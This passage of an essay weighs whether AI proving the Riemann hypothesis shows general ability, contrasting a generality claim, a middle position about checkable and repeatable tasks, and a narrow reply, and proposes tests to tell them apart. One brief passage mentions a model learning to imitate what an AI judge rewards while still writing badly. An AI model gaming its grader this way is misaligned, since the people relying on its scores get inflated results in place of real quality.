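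AI was further behind in physical work. A week after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This suggests that Erdil didn't think AI could already do such jobs, though it is one expert's prediction and not a test result.

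These failures are evidence against the generality claim if "general" means able to do most of the jobs that people can do, because machines solved hard open problems without that ability. Patel's podcast is only one small employer, and a model with better tools might manage. But Patel attributes the failures to the models lacking a basic ability to learn, which a human editor would use to improve over months. If he is right, the proofs also didn't require learning from experience as efficiently as people do. They could still have required a weaker kind of generality, because GPT-6 can do far more than any chess engine.

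### Ability across checkable tasks

This evidence suggests a *middle position* between the generality claim and the narrow reply. On this view, a system that can solve hard open problems is also good at other checkable tasks, or can easily become good at them, but it may be much weaker at work that is hard to test reliably.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the Riemann proof. In the post that Zvi reproduces, he compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger, but the same production line might be able to enrich it further. He grants that earlier successes might have come from AI picking out famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but he doesn't think this explains the Riemann proof.

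Bubeck and Ryu of OpenAI are also optimistic that strength in mathematics will extend to other sciences. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck argues that a long proof demands consistent reasoning because one mistake can ruin it, so a system that can write one must be able to find and fix its own errors. He expects this ability to be useful in biology and materials science, and compares the models to students who study mathematics to learn to think logically.

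The studies of human students give that comparison little support, but Bubeck's point that OpenAI's training methods are general doesn't depend on it. As an example of how such methods can spread, Patel points to reasoning models, which first succeeded at school mathematics and simple programming problems and are now useful in many fields.

The middle position has two versions. The first is about methods: developers can make a model good at any checkable task by training it on that task. The second is that the finished system, if it is good at some checkable tasks, will also be good at others it wasn't trained on. A mathematical prover would itself be a risk in other domains only if the second version were true. Yudkowsky's statement and Bubeck's remark about general methods support the first version, while Bubeck's argument about finding errors supports the second.

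The middle position also helps explain why AI achieved superhuman research before broad autonomy in the real world, an order Snider considers a lucky coincidence. If models improve fastest where their developers can check the results, they should become good at mathematics before they become good at running a business. Snider hopes to use the interval for AI safety, for instance by having AI work out what billions of features inside neural networks do. The interval could be short if, as a commenter replied, an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis and write code would also make an excellent assistant for building more powerful AI.

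### Why much real work is hard to train on

People often can't agree on what a correct result would be. Kucharski gives an example from programming, which is usually considered easy to check. A program that produces forecasts may run perfectly and pass every test, but somebody still has to decide whether its assumptions are defensible. Patel discusses a related objection from Cindy Wu. Training an AI towards a goal requires a measure of success that the AI can't exploit, and Wu thinks turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building general AI.

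Patel argues in the interview with Sanderson that checking isn't the only difficulty. It is easy to tell whether a model has bought the right item from a website. But current models need a huge number of attempts to learn a skill, and a shop will soon block a program that goes through its checkout a thousand times. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of work.

A developer can make hundreds of identical copies of a programming project and have the model attempt the same change in each. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what the model did. Somebody who starts a business can't go back to the first day and try again, and if they start another one, the customers and competitors will be different. The founder can easily measure the profit, but it is hard to know which decisions produced it.

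The middle position should therefore be corrected slightly, to predict rapid progress on tasks that developers can both check and repeat easily. Playing chess, writing formal proofs and writing code meet both conditions. Online shopping meets only the first. Deciding whether a legal judgment is fair arguably meets neither.

The range of tasks that can be checked automatically can also grow. Patel describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. A second model graded the proofs, and a third checked the second's grading. If AI grading were also reliable for essays and business plans, many more tasks would become checkable.

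Sanderson doubts that language models are reliable enough to judge essays. They can usually tell a good student essay from a mediocre one, but may not be able to tell a good one from something people would want to read. Patel adds that a model trained to score well with such a judge can learn to imitate the features the judge rewards and still write badly. Progress in proofs may therefore be a poor guide to progress in writing, even when a language model marks both.

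Sanderson also thinks that how far success in mathematics extends to other work depends on how the machine achieved it. Before the Riemann proof, he considered two ways AI might find one. It might connect subjects in which it was already strong, which he thought was quite different from what most office jobs need. Or it might build a new theory, in which case he would be surprised if that much intelligence didn't also affect the rest of the economy. The proof fits the first description better, from what mathematicians have understood of it so far. By Sanderson's test, it is not strong evidence that AI is about to master office work.

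Even if the middle position is correct now, the limits it describes may be temporary. Patel thinks AI research has plenty of good measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI that became very good at improving results on these measures might produce a successor that learned as efficiently as people. The successor would not need thousands of attempts at each task, so it would matter much less that real work is hard to repeat. Wu's objection would still apply to work where people can't define success.

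### What would tell the three positions apart

The clearest test would be to train a system only on mathematics until it had solved several hard open problems, and then give it a modest amount of training in other subjects. These should include some in which answers can be checked, such as programming and circuit design, and some in which they cannot, such as managing people.

| What the system can then learn quickly | Generality claim | Middle position | Narrow reply |
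|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing outside mathematics | Strong evidence against | Evidence against | Strong evidence for |
| Other checkable tasks, but little else | Evidence against | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| Nearly everything | Evidence for | Evidence against | Evidence against |

A single clear case in the top row would be strong evidence against the generality claim, but one system that learned quickly would not settle the question.

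Tests of existing models are easier to arrange but harder to interpret. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which the models have not practised, and seeing whether scores on it follow the common factor, but outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on. A company could run a much better test by leaving one subject with checkable answers out of a new model's training. If the model still did well at that subject, this would support the version of the middle position about finished systems. If it did badly until the company put the subject back, only the version about methods could still be true.

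Whoever runs such a test should decide which tasks are checkable before seeing the results. Otherwise, people who favour the middle position could call every success checkable and every failure uncheckable, and no result could count against their position. One could sort the tasks by how much work each check takes, how often independent experts agree about the result, and how many times a developer can repeat the task from the same starting point.

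Trends over time would also help to test the boundary in the middle position. In METR's 2025 data, computer use was about two years behind mathematics but improving at a similar rate. The boundary is only a matter of timing if work that is hard to check or repeat keeps following mathematics after a fixed delay, and real if management and writing hardly change while mathematics and programming keep advancing.

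Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. Most games are easy to score and restart, so this could happen under the middle position if companies trained models on thousands of games. It would be much better evidence of general ability if a model with no training on games could learn an unfamiliar one in a few hours, as a person can.
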